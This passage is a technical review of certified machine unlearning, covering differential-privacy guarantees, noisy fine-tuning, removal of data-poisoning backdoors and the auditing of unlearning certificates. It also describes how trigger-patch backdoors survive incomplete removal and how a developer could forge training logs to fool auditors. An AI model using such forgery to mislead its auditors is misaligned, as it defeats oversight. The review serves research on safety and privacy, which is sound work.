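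Repetition has the same effect on a smaller scale. According to the VaultGemma report, Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. By the basic rule, ignoring δ, seven copies raise the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. More detailed accounting of the noise gives better figures for small groups, but the guarantee still weakens as the group grows.

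A developer could instead aim for ε = 1 for the concept as a whole, which requires ε = 0.00001 for each document. But differential privacy would apply the same limit to any other group of 100,000 documents, including those that teach contract law or organic farming. The model would hardly learn anything that it could learn only from such a group.

Certified unlearning avoids this because the developer names the documents to remove. Its definition applies a single ε to the whole forget set, however many documents it contains. A larger forget set can instead increase the sensitivity, which is the most that removing the set can change the result. For the noisy count at ε = 1, hiding the removal of one record requires noise with an average error of 1. Removing 100,000 records at once changes the count by up to 100,000, so the average error has to be 100,000. An unlearning algorithm can add less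 noise if it first moves the model towards the reference, because the noise then has to hide only the remaining distance. That distance may still be hard to bound for a large forget set.

### The documents that a search misses

A certificate for a large forget set would cover only the documents in that set, even if it were strict and took little compute. Suppose that 100,000 training documents teach a dangerous technique and a classifier finds 95% of them. The developer deletes these 95,000 and retrains from scratch, which satisfies the standard definition with ε = 0. But this reference model has still trained on the other 5,000 documents. Data filtering has the same weakness, since a filter can remove only the documents it detects.

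One could try to extend the certificate to the missed documents using group privacy. If training had also satisfied differential privacy with ε = 0.01 for each document, the 5,000 missed documents would add 50 to the certificate's ε. Because the guarantee depends on e^ε, this would loosen it by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, too much to provide useful assurance.

Making the classifier less selective finds more of the missing documents but also flags harmless ones. In a training set of 100 million documents, wrongly flagging one harmless document in a thousand adds about 100,000 harmless documents to the forget set, as many as there are documents that teach the technique. To be certified, the model would then also have to lose what it learned from the harmless documents.

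*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the earliest experiments on how much the missed documents matter. The goal was to repair image classifiers after someone had tampered with the training data. In one test, Goel and colleagues put a small white patch in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and gave all 500 the same label. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. They assumed that a developer finds a random fraction of the altered images, deletes them and retrains.

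Retraining did not help when the developer had found fewer than 80% of the altered images. Even at 80%, when only 100 altered images remained among almost 50,000, retraining did not remove the effect. Goel and colleagues concluded that retraining is no longer the gold standard when the forget set is incomplete. Unlearning methods that imitate retraining generally failed too.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which does not imitate retraining, did much better. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the forget set. It removed the effect of the patch when the developer had found only 10% of the altered images, although it reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely in another test, in which Goel and colleagues had swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. The effect of the patch was concentrated in a few weights, while the confusion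 between cats and dogs was spread over many. Knowledge of virology is probably more like this confusion, because the model uses much of that knowledge for harmless biology.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explained more of the pattern by also considering how much the unwanted examples have in common, which it calls statistical regularity. If a few randomly mislabeled images remain, the model learns wrong labels for those images and little else, but if a few images with the white patch remain, it relearns the rule that connects the patch to the label and applies it wherever the patch appears. Retraining therefore fails more suddenly when the examples share a pattern. Papers on the same laboratory technique have a lot in common, so the missed ones could restore much of the knowledge. But a technique is far more complicated than a white patch, and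 a model may need many more examples to learn it.

Schoepf and colleagues accept that training on the remaining data will bring the corruption back. Their method adds new neurons to the network, directs the returning corruption into them and then switches them off. They tested discovery rates from 10% to 100% with random label errors, swapped classes and a hidden trigger. Their method was the only one that performed well throughout, but the tests were again on image classifiers. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as deteriorating rapidly below 80% discovery.

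Results on language models are less consistent. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), hiding up to about 30% of each document in the forget set hardly changed how well unlearning worked. The paper also cites work in which a small subset of the forget set was as effective as the whole. But *Confess What You Know* found that an incomplete request leaves memorized data behind. These findings may be compatible, since a sample can represent what many documents share but not the details that appear in only one.

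To remove a concept using only a small sample of documents about it, an unlearning method must affect more than the sample. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a model that was supposed to unlearn the steps for theft and also became less able to explain how to make a bomb. They also cite models that stopped producing a specific forbidden answer but still gave the same information in other words. Removing knowledge beyond the sample is desirable for concept removal, but it can violate a record removal certificate, because the reference model was trained on the remaining documents and still has that knowledge.

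During training, developers can also prepare for documents they have missed. *Selective Gradient Masking*, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), directs unwanted knowledge into designated weights. In an artificial bilingual dataset, very little information from missed documents leaked into the other weights. However, the method helps only developers who choose the concept before training.

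### Objections to the distinction

It is unclear whether the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" describe the procedure or its outcome. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that both usually work by giving an algorithm specific data, and that the same procedure can have no effect, remove one example or remove a whole concept. Stating the reference model avoids this ambiguity because it specifies the outcome.

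Triantafillou and colleagues think it is worthwhile to coordinate definitions across the literature, even if each paper explains its own problem, because people otherwise borrow unsuitable tests. They admit that this would be a big task in such a large literature. A membership inference attack, for example, tests whether a model was trained on a particular document. If the attack fails on every document in the forget set, this is evidence that the records were removed. However, the model may still retain knowledge of the concept, and the attack may still succeed on related documents outside the forget set.

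Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the term for concept removal, while *Position*, also from 2026, proposes reserving it for deleting a precisely specified forget set. *Position* would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if researchers tied them to explicit guarantees. Both papers hold that an unlearning claim means little without its reference model, but they disagree about whether retraining can define the removal of a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues think it can, provided that the full concept set exists. *Position* treats most such goals as decisions about what a model should be allowed to do, which no training set can determine.

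### Concepts without a retraining reference

*Position* gives the example of a request to forget bomb-making, where a developer has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Smaller requests raise similar questions. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A request to forget the novelist Stephen King might cover biographical facts, the novels themselves or reviews of the film adaptations.

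A developer can still issue a certificate despite such decisions by writing down a rule, applying it to every training document and treating the matches as the full concept set. The certificate would then be exact for that rule. But two companies could both certify the removal of "pathogen enhancement" after deleting quite different documents, so an outsider would need to see the rules to compare their claims. Distributional unlearning, a related proposal, describes the concept as a probability distribution, which leads to a different kind of guarantee.

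For some abilities, there is no sensible rule for choosing which training data to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which means finding the outlines of objects in an image. A model can learn it from almost any photographs, so no particular subset is responsible and there is no meaningful model trained without it. They exclude such abilities from their definition. Some skills a weapons project needs may be similar. Troubleshooting a failed experiment, for instance, draws on general reasoning and on ordinary laboratory work in many fields.

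A model can also acquire a concept without training on any document that expresses it. *Position* points out that a retrained model may still answer a question because the same information appears in paraphrases or independent sources. A careful search could in principle find those and add them to the full concept set. It is harder to deal with documents that are individually harmless but together reveal the dangerous step. Suppose one paper describes which property lets a virus spread between mammals, and another, on vaccine production, describes how to alter that property. Neither describes enhancing a pathogen, but a model trained on both might infer how to do it.

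Definition 4.1 offers no protection in this case. If the reference model can infer the technique from the remaining documents, the unlearned model may infer it too, even with a valid certificate that has ε = 0 and covers every explicit document. More capable models make this worse because they can infer the technique from less information. The developer could enlarge the full concept set to include every paper that contributes a step, but the reference model would then lack much of the biology that vaccine researchers need.

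## How clipping and noise produce a certificate

Most certified methods that take less compute than retraining move the trained weights towards those retraining would have produced, prove a limit on the remaining distance, and add random noise to hide it.

### From distance to indistinguishability

A limit on the distance between two sets of weights does not limit how differently the two models behave. Suppose a toy network has ten layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. If every weight is 2, an input of 1 produces an output of 1,024. If every weight is 2.1, the output is 1,668, even though the two sets of weights are only 0.32 apart. Guaranteeing similar behavior would also require a limit on how much the output changes when the weights change, which is hard to establish for a deep network.

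Noise avoids this problem. The usual choice is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every weight. Basaran and colleagues use the standard formula for the curve's standard deviation:

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Δ is the sensitivity, here the largest possible distance between the unlearned and reference weights before noise is added. The formula holds for ε below 1. The noise turns each model into a distribution over possible weights. These distributions are so much wider than the distance between their centers that both inequalities in the definition hold, and so do the limits on what the unlearned model can do. The certificate remains valid even if the noise makes both models useless.

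### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training these models means finding the lowest point of the loss, which is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. At the lowest point, w\*, the slope is zero. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly, so the lowest point moves. The method estimates its new position in one step:

w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹g

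Here g is the deleted example's contribution to the slope of the loss at w\*, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining examples curves. The update is one step of Newton's method, which treats that loss as exactly quadratic and moves to its minimum.

For least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step reaches the retrained model exactly and needs no noise. For logistic regression the step lands slightly off, where the loss still has a small slope. Guo and colleagues prove that this slope is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples, C limits the slope from any one example, γ limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression, γ is 1/4 and C is 1, so a million examples and λ = 0.01 give a limit of about 0.01.

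The direction of the leftover slope could still reveal which example is missing. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random tilt to the loss during training, in the form of a term b · w where b is a random vector. An observer then can't tell whether a small slope comes from a deletion or from a slightly different tilt. Each deletion uses part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer has to retrain.

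In one test, Guo and colleagues classified a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on other images. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Deleting many examples at once is harder because the worst-case limit on the leftover slope grows with the square of their number, so the limit for 1,000 examples is about a million times as high as for one.

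The certificate in this test covers only the final, linear layer. That is enough when the earlier layers were not trained on the private images, but in a language model most of the hazardous knowledge would probably be in the earlier layers. Guo and colleagues show that a developer can train those layers with differential privacy and add the ε of that training to the ε of the final layer's certificate. On photographs of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained with differential privacy throughout.

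The Newton step does not extend to large neural networks. Their loss has many low points, and training without an example may lead to a different one, which a single step from w\* would miss. The Hessian also has n² entries for n weights, or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights.

Certification can be difficult even for linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) explains why a single Newton step is not enough in high dimensions and compares it with two steps. The proof also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) tested this assumption on a regression model with 1,537 weights in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton method could certify only an ε of about 4,000. It became competitive with their method after 5,000 or more steps.

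### Removal without the original data

The Newton step requires the Hessian of the retained data, but the original training data may no longer exist or may belong to another company. Basaran and colleagues instead compute the Hessian on a surrogate dataset of similar material, subtract the forget set's contribution, and take the usual Newton step. The developer must still have the forget set to do this.

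Because the surrogate gives only an estimate of the curvature, the step can have a larger error, so the method has to add more noise. The noise increases with the total variation distance between the original and surrogate data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The proof assumes this distance is known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the model and the surrogate data, and Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee.

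The method also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that has curvature of at least α > 0 in every direction. If the largest curvature is β, the noise formula no longer applies once the forget set reaches a fraction α/β of the data. If β is 100 times α, this limit is 1% of the data.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid all assumptions about the loss. Their main algorithm takes the vector of trained weights and, if it is longer than a chosen length C₀, shortens it to C₀. Researchers call this clipping. The algorithm then repeats the following update, using only the retained data:

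x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · (clip(g_t, C₁) + λx_t) + ξ_{t+1}

Here x_t is the vector of weights after t steps, and g_t is the gradient on a batch of retained examples, clipped to length at most C₁. The learning rate is γ, λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each weight. After enough noisy steps to reach the desired ε and δ, the developer fine-tunes the model on the retained data in the ordinary way. This fine-tuning is post-processing, so the guarantee still holds.

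The proof compares this run with a hypothetical one that starts from a retrained model. After the initial clipping, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart, regardless of how the original model was trained. Both runs then follow the same update rule, and neither uses the forget set. Each step's clipped gradients can push the models apart by at most 2γC₁, while the added noise hides part of the distance between them.

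Hiding a distance a behind noise σ adds qa²/(2σ²) to the Rényi divergence of order q. Because this term grows with the square of the distance, hiding half the distance at each of two steps adds only half as much in total. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by iteration. Earlier proofs needed a smooth, convex loss to stop the two runs from drifting apart, but gradient clipping limits the drift for any loss.

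Without the pull towards zero (λ = 0), the noise needed for T steps is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Adding steps at first reduces the noise needed per step, but it also gives the models more time to drift apart. The noise per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is 100 steps with σ of about 2, whereas a single step would require σ of about 9.7. But the noise from 100 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 20 per weight, so the method works only if training can repair the damage.

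Koloskova and colleagues also offer a variant that clips the whole weight vector at every step. Each step then leaves ε unchanged and multiplies δ by a factor below 1. The variant takes fewer steps but may need more noise per step when the learning rate is small.

They tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random 10% of the training data. The networks had about 4,000 weights for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 run they describe in detail, the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. Unlearned models took 10 epochs, or passes through the data, to reach 40% accuracy and 23 or 24 to reach 50%, while retrained models took 18 and 30.

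In another test, Koloskova and colleagues trained and unlearned only a small set of final layers on top of a frozen ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the unlearned model reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, only two fewer than retraining needed. A model trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20%, even at ε = 50.

Little of the original model may survive the noise. In the CIFAR-10 settings for a budget of 10 epochs, the algorithm clipped the vector of 20,000 weights to a length of 0.1 and added noise with a combined length of about 39. Koloskova and colleagues describe the result as a new starting point that preserves some information from the original model. But their guarantee applies to any two starting points, so a network with random weights put through the same noisy steps would be hard to distinguish from that result.

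In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) argue more generally that a method with this kind of guarantee can't preserve accuracy and also be much faster than the best available retraining. The guarantee covers every starting point, so if noisy fine-tuning reliably produces a good model in a given number of steps, the same steps must produce one from random weights almost as reliably. Running them from random weights would be a way to retrain in the same number of steps. If this argument holds, the old weights probably explain little of the time saved on CIFAR-10.

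### The noise for a billion weights

The number of weights makes the problem worse. With a sensitivity of 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian formula gives

σ = (1/0.5) · √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 9.7

for each weight. This figure does not depend on the number of weights, d, but the length of the whole noise vector is about σ√d. For a billion weights, that is 9.7 × 31,600, or about 306,000, to hide a distance of 1. The mechanism has to add noise in every direction because the proof does not assume anything about the direction in which the two models differ.

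Suppose a typical weight has a size of 0.02. A vector of a billion such weights has a length of about 632, so the noise would be nearly 500 times as long as the weight vector. To keep the noise down to 1% of a typical weight, the developer would have to prove that removing the forget set moves the weights by a total distance of at most 0.00002. Raising δ a hundredfold to 0.001 hardly helps, since it lowers σ only to 7.6.

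Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method harder to apply to very large models. A developer can reduce the damage by proving a smaller sensitivity or by adding noise to fewer weights at a time. The developer can also add noise to only one part of the network, but then has to show that the rest contains nothing from the forget set.

### Noise in blocks

Dolgova and Stich ran standard noisy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that, with the proof technique Koloskova and colleagues used, the noise per step can't go below a certain floor, no matter how many steps the algorithm takes. Dolgova and Stich state that a different algorithm or analysis might give a valid guarantee with less noise, so their result does not rule out certified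 unlearning of large networks.

Their own method keeps the noise level σ but divides the space of weights into k orthogonal blocks and runs noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time while the others stay frozen. With equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is shorter by a factor of √k. In the example with a billion weights, ten blocks would reduce its length from 306,000 to about 97,000. Each step does less damage, but the total noise is no smaller because every block eventually receives it.

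They also replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a measured one. They train ten pairs of models, using the same random seeds and data order within each pair. One model trains on all the data and the other trains with the unwanted examples replaced. They measure how far apart the two models' weights end up, then use the results to choose a high value, Δ(ρ), that the true distance should exceed with probability at most ρ. This avoids the argument about random starting points, because the guarantee now covers only models that start close together.

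The certificate is valid only if the measured distance is large enough. Ten pairs are weak evidence for a guarantee with δ = 0.00001. Even if all ten distances are below the chosen value, a new pair could exceed it with a probability of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Measuring ten pairs also takes up to twenty training runs. A developer can reuse the measurement for similar deletions, but for a large language model the first measurement would take far more compute than retraining once. If later measurements show that the estimate was too low, the developer can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning.

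Dolgova and Stich tested the method on ResNet-18, ViT-Tiny and an MNIST network with 4.36 million weights, with δ = 0.00001 and several values of ε. Accuracy dropped less and recovered better with blocks than without them, and the number of blocks (two, four or ten) made little difference. After one class was deleted from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model reached 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes and retraining took 46, though the time for unlearning can't include the training runs used to measure the distance.

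### Noise fitted to each example

When every deletion uses the same noise level, that level has to be high enough for the most influential example, although most examples influence the model much less. Guo and colleagues found that, among images of handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove. Benarroch and colleagues therefore calculate a separate noise level for each deletion.

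At each training step, an example can move the weights by at most the learning rate times the length of its gradient. The method adds up these maximum movements over all of training. If the loss is strongly convex, each later step shrinks the effect of earlier ones, so the earlier movements add less to the total. The noise is proportional to this total. When training involves no randomness and the loss is smooth and convex, the developer needs to store only one number per example.

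Benarroch and colleagues tested a version for noisy training on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms. They trained only its final layer, which has 1,537 weights, on 38,400 image patches. At ε = 1 and δ = 1/38,400, deleting a patch required a median of 11 times less noise than the uniform level. At the much stricter ε = 0.1, the typical error after deleting one of five representative patches was between 0.8 and 3.0 meters in most cases, compared with 4.5 meters under uniform noise.

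The certificate covers only one deletion request. The noise level also reveals a little about the deleted example, and accounting for this requires a separate calculation. For a group of examples, the method uses the length of their combined gradient. Documents on the same laboratory technique probably push the weights in similar directions, so their effects would add up and the savings would be smaller for a concept than for unrelated records. Benarroch and colleagues have no such certificate for deep networks because they can't yet bound an example's influence when training is nonlinear.

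### Training with differential privacy first

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) adds the noise before any deletion request arrives. The developer trains a base model with differential privacy, stores it, and fine-tunes a copy on the original data for release. When someone requests a deletion, the developer discards the released model and fine-tunes the base model again on everything except the forget set. The forget set can influence the new model only through the base model, so the base model's differential privacy guarantee also applies to the new model.

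There are two ways to protect the base model. DP-SGD, the standard method, clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. DP-MLM, which takes less compute, changes the training text instead, mostly by replacing noun phrases with randomly chosen words of similar meaning.

Al Mahmud and colleagues tested the framework on two language models, Microsoft's Phi-1.5B and Meta's Llama2-7B. They trained both on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of it. Unlearning took half as many epochs as retraining on the remaining questions. With DP-MLM at ε = 1 and a 5% deletion, Llama2-7B scored 0.532 on a combined measure of usefulness, compared with 0.571 for the retrained model and 0.579 for an ordinary model trained on all of TOFU.

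The guarantee covers only the additional training on TOFU. Microsoft and Meta had already trained the models without this protection, so the certificate does not cover any virology knowledge from that earlier training.

Even for TOFU, the guarantee is weaker than one would expect from ε = 1. Al Mahmud and colleagues note that the privacy loss from DP-MLM adds up over the words it replaces, so 20 replacements at ε = 1 each would give a total of 20. DP-MLM doesn't protect the words it leaves unchanged. A 5% deletion also contains 200 question-answer pairs, and group privacy multiplies ε by 200. In the DP-SGD tests, the results for Phi-1.5B were almost the same at ε = 0.5 and ε = 100, although the guarantee at ε = 100 is practically worthless.

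Al Mahmud and colleagues designed the framework to remove specific details and keep the general meaning. The framework suits personal data and copyrighted text better than a hazardous concept, because the general meaning of a hazardous concept is the dangerous part.

### The largest certified models

The table compares the largest model in each set of experiments with the part that the certificate covers.

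| Source | Largest model | Trained weights covered | Deleted data | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benarroch and colleagues | Regression on a frozen image network | 1,537 | One image patch | 1 | 1/38,400 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Final layers on a frozen ResNet-18 | About 20,000 | 10% of the images | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Dolgova and Stich | ResNet-18 | About 11 million | 10% of the images, or one class | Several values | 0.00001 |
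| Al Mahmud and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 7 billion, for the TOFU training only | Up to 10% of TOFU | 0.5 to 100 | 0 |

Llama2-7B is the largest of these models, but its certificate covers only 4,000 questions and answers. VaultGemma's guarantee covers all of its initial training but protects only single sequences. ResNet-18 is the largest network from which an algorithm removed a whole forget set with a certificate for all the weights and all the training data, but that certificate depends on a measured distance. The largest networks that were certified without a measured distance and remained usable had about 20,000 trained weights. A language model with 100 billion weights has about 9,000 times as many as ResNet-18, so at the same σ its noise vector would be about 95 times as long.

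## Auditing a claimed certificate

A certificate rests on a proof, but the proof's assumptions may not hold for the model in question, the developer may have set the sensitivity too low, or the code may not do what the proof describes. An audit tests the claim by experiment. The claimed ε and δ limit how reliably anyone can tell unlearned models from reference models, so the claim is false if an auditor can tell them apart more reliably than this limit allows.

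### From error rates to a bound on ε

The auditor trains many reference models without the forget set, each with a new random seed. The auditor also trains the same number of models on all the data and runs the unlearning algorithm on each. The auditor then takes one model at a time and guesses which group it came from using a distinguisher, which can be any rule. The auditor has to develop this rule on separate models, because a rule fitted to the test models would seem more accurate than it is.

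As before, F is the false alarm rate and M is the miss rate. Rearranging the two inequalities in the definition shows that ε is at least ln((1 − δ − M)/F) and at least ln((1 − δ − F)/M). The auditor doesn't know the true rates, only the number of errors in a limited number of runs. The auditor therefore replaces each rate with the highest value that is still plausible given those errors, written F⁺ and M⁺. In the form that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use, the lower bound is

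ε_LB = max{ ln((1 − δ − F⁺)/M⁺), ln((1 − δ − M⁺)/F⁺) }.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 models per side and the distinguisher makes no errors. Its true error rates may still be above zero. A distinguisher with an error rate of 2.95% would make no errors on 100 models 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence for each rate, F⁺ and M⁺ are both 0.0295. With a negligible δ, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5. This would refute a claim of ε = 1 but not ε = 4. If the distinguisher makes ten errors on each side, the bound falls to about 1.6.

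| Models per side, no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | None above 0 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds only about 2.3 to the best possible lower bound on ε. Refuting a claim of ε = 10 would take about 66,000 models per side, even with a perfect distinguisher.

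An audit can refute a certificate but can't prove one, because the definition covers every distinguisher, dataset and forget set, and an auditor tries only a few of each. A low bound may mean the guarantee is strong or the distinguisher is weak. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an algorithm releases the original model once in 1,000 runs, an auditor who tests 100 unlearned models will see no sign of it about 90% of the time.

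### An audit of six algorithms

Training a whole model to get a single guess is wasteful, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted a technique from audits of differential privacy that gets thousands of guesses from each model. They set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100. In each run, they trained a small network on a random half of these images and 40,500 others, then unlearned that half. The auditor was given the unlearned model and had to guess which of the 4,500 images it had been trained on. The auditor could skip the hardest cases and made 3,000 guesses per run, of which 1,500 would be right by chance.

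This design also deals with a difficulty in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' definition, which doesn't specify the reference algorithm, so an auditor can't simply train reference models. If two runs share the same retained data, both unlearned models must be close to the same reference, whatever it is, so they can differ from each other by at most 2ε. The audit therefore compares unlearned models only with one another and halves the resulting bound.

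Four methods were tested on CIFAR-100 and on a network with about 825,000 weights that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The first only fine-tunes the model on the retained data, the second applies gradient ascent to the forget set before fine-tuning, the third alternates between gradient ascent and fine-tuning, and the fourth takes a Newton step and adds noise.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
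|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Interleaved | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |
| Newton step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The numbers are lower bounds on ε. A bound of 80 means some outcome is more than 10³⁴ times as likely for one procedure as for the other, so these methods provide no useful guarantee on the images. The low result for gradient ascent on Shakespeare is harder to interpret, because this attack may have missed what remained.

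Of these four methods, only the Newton step came with a certificate. Its proof assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have, so the bound of 142.5 doesn't contradict the theorem. It does show that the certificate is unreliable for a network like this one. The calculation also assumes that δ = 0, whereas certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. However, a failure that should happen once in 100,000 runs cannot explain an attack that succeeds in run after run.

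The audit did not refute any certificate whose assumptions held. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the variant of noisy fine-tuning that clips the whole weight vector at every step. They got a lower bound on ε of about zero at every setting, even with a target ε of 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Either the method leaks far less than its proof allows, or the attack was too weak to find the leak.

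Because the noise hid the effect of single images, the auditor in this test had to guess about batches of images instead, using six batches of 750. By the paper's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have supported a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2, so the test could not have contradicted a claim of ε = 10, let alone 100,000.

The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retained data and adds noise at the end. The bounds were again very small. But the proof requires every training step to use the entire dataset, and under that restriction the original model reached an accuracy of only about 4%, so it had learned little that it could leak.

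Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited the perturbed Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues on a convex model with a single weight, where testing 100,000 models per side takes little compute. At a certified ε of 1, 10 and 20, the audit's lower bounds on ε were 0.39, 2.5 and 4.4, well below the certified values even in this simple case.

The audits of uncertified methods took 50 practice runs and 10 test runs, each with its own training and unlearning. The audit of noisy fine-tuning took 1,000 practice runs, 50 for each of the 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, plus 100 test runs. A developer who could train a large language model that many times would not need unlearning to save compute.

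### Membership inference

Researchers often audit a single unlearned model with a membership inference attack, which works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. A simple version labels an example as training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Stronger versions account for some examples being easier than others. The attacker trains models with and without a given example, records each model's confidence on it, and fits one bell curve to each group. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the audited model's confidence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues made their guesses this way, converting each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, which spreads out high confidences.

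An attack's raw success rate can suggest leakage where there is none. Hsu and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch without half the images of one class, then applied an attack that learns to separate training images from test images. The attack classified 77.5% of the removed images as training images, although the models had not been trained on them.

Tu and colleagues define a game that corrects for this by averaging the attacker's advantage over all the ways of dividing the data, so that each image is in the forget set as often as in the test set. If the attacker tends to call a certain image "training data" regardless of the model, this bias raises both rates equally and cancels out, which is why a retrained model always scores zero.

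An auditor can't try every possible division, but two are enough if they mirror each other. In Tu and colleagues' SWAP test, the auditor unlearns one set and uses the other for comparison, then swaps the sets, repeats the process and averages the results. Two randomly chosen divisions are not enough, because if they overlap, an attacker can reach the maximum advantage of 1 against any method, even retraining, by recognizing the images and ignoring the model.

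Tu and colleagues first posted this work in 2024 and published it at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. In the preprint's CIFAR-10 test, the attackers' advantage was 0.41 without unlearning, 0.11 after Selective Synaptic Dampening, and 0.007 after retraining. Two methods that changed only the network's final layer left the advantage at about 0.42 and 0.43, no better than without unlearning.

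A good score in this game is still weak evidence for a certificate. Under Tu and colleagues' theorem, an advantage of 0.41 is compatible with any ε above about 0.42. A developer could leave the model untouched and claim ε = 0.5, and these attacks would not disprove the claim. The attacks test one example at a time. The game also allows attacks that combine evidence from many examples, but Tu and colleagues knew of none available.

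### Slightly altered examples

An auditor who tests only the original examples can also miss residual knowledge that shows up on altered copies. Hsu and colleagues measure this knowledge by making many small random changes to a forgotten image. They divide the share of altered copies that the unlearned model labels correctly by the share that a retrained model labels correctly. If the unlearned model gets 60% right and the retrained one 50%, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some trace of the image.

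Hsu and colleagues accept that searching for revealing changes is post-processing, which preserves indistinguishability. But they consider particular models drawn from the two distributions, and show that the ratio of probabilities for these models can exceed e^(2ε) with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this probability is about 3 in 100,000. A second theorem, which they describe as showing that disagreement is inevitable, contains the same small factor. Neither result can explain how much residual knowledge they found, and most of the methods they tested on CIFAR-10 had no certificate.

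They also assume that the two models would be identical if ε = δ = 0. But even two retrained models can disagree, so to show that a ratio above 1 comes from the forgotten image, an auditor would have to compare it with the ratios between pairs of retrained models.

Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy that fine-tunes the model to stop recognizing altered copies. After they used it to unlearn half of one CIFAR-10 class, the model labeled about 85% of the removed images correctly, compared with about 91% for retrained models. They acknowledge a trade-off, because protecting against larger changes makes the loss less smooth, which increases the ε that a proof can guarantee.

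### Forged training records

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't tell which data produced them. A training record logs the weights before and after each step, along with the batch of examples used. An auditor can repeat each step and check that it leads to the next set of weights, within a small error allowed because different hardware rounds differently. However, Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge such a record.

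To forge the log, the developer revisits each step that used the deleted example, tries many random batches without it and records the batch whose step comes closest to the original. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended about 0.000001 away from the recorded weights. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001. They also proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow, because the averages of large batches from the same source are nearly equal.

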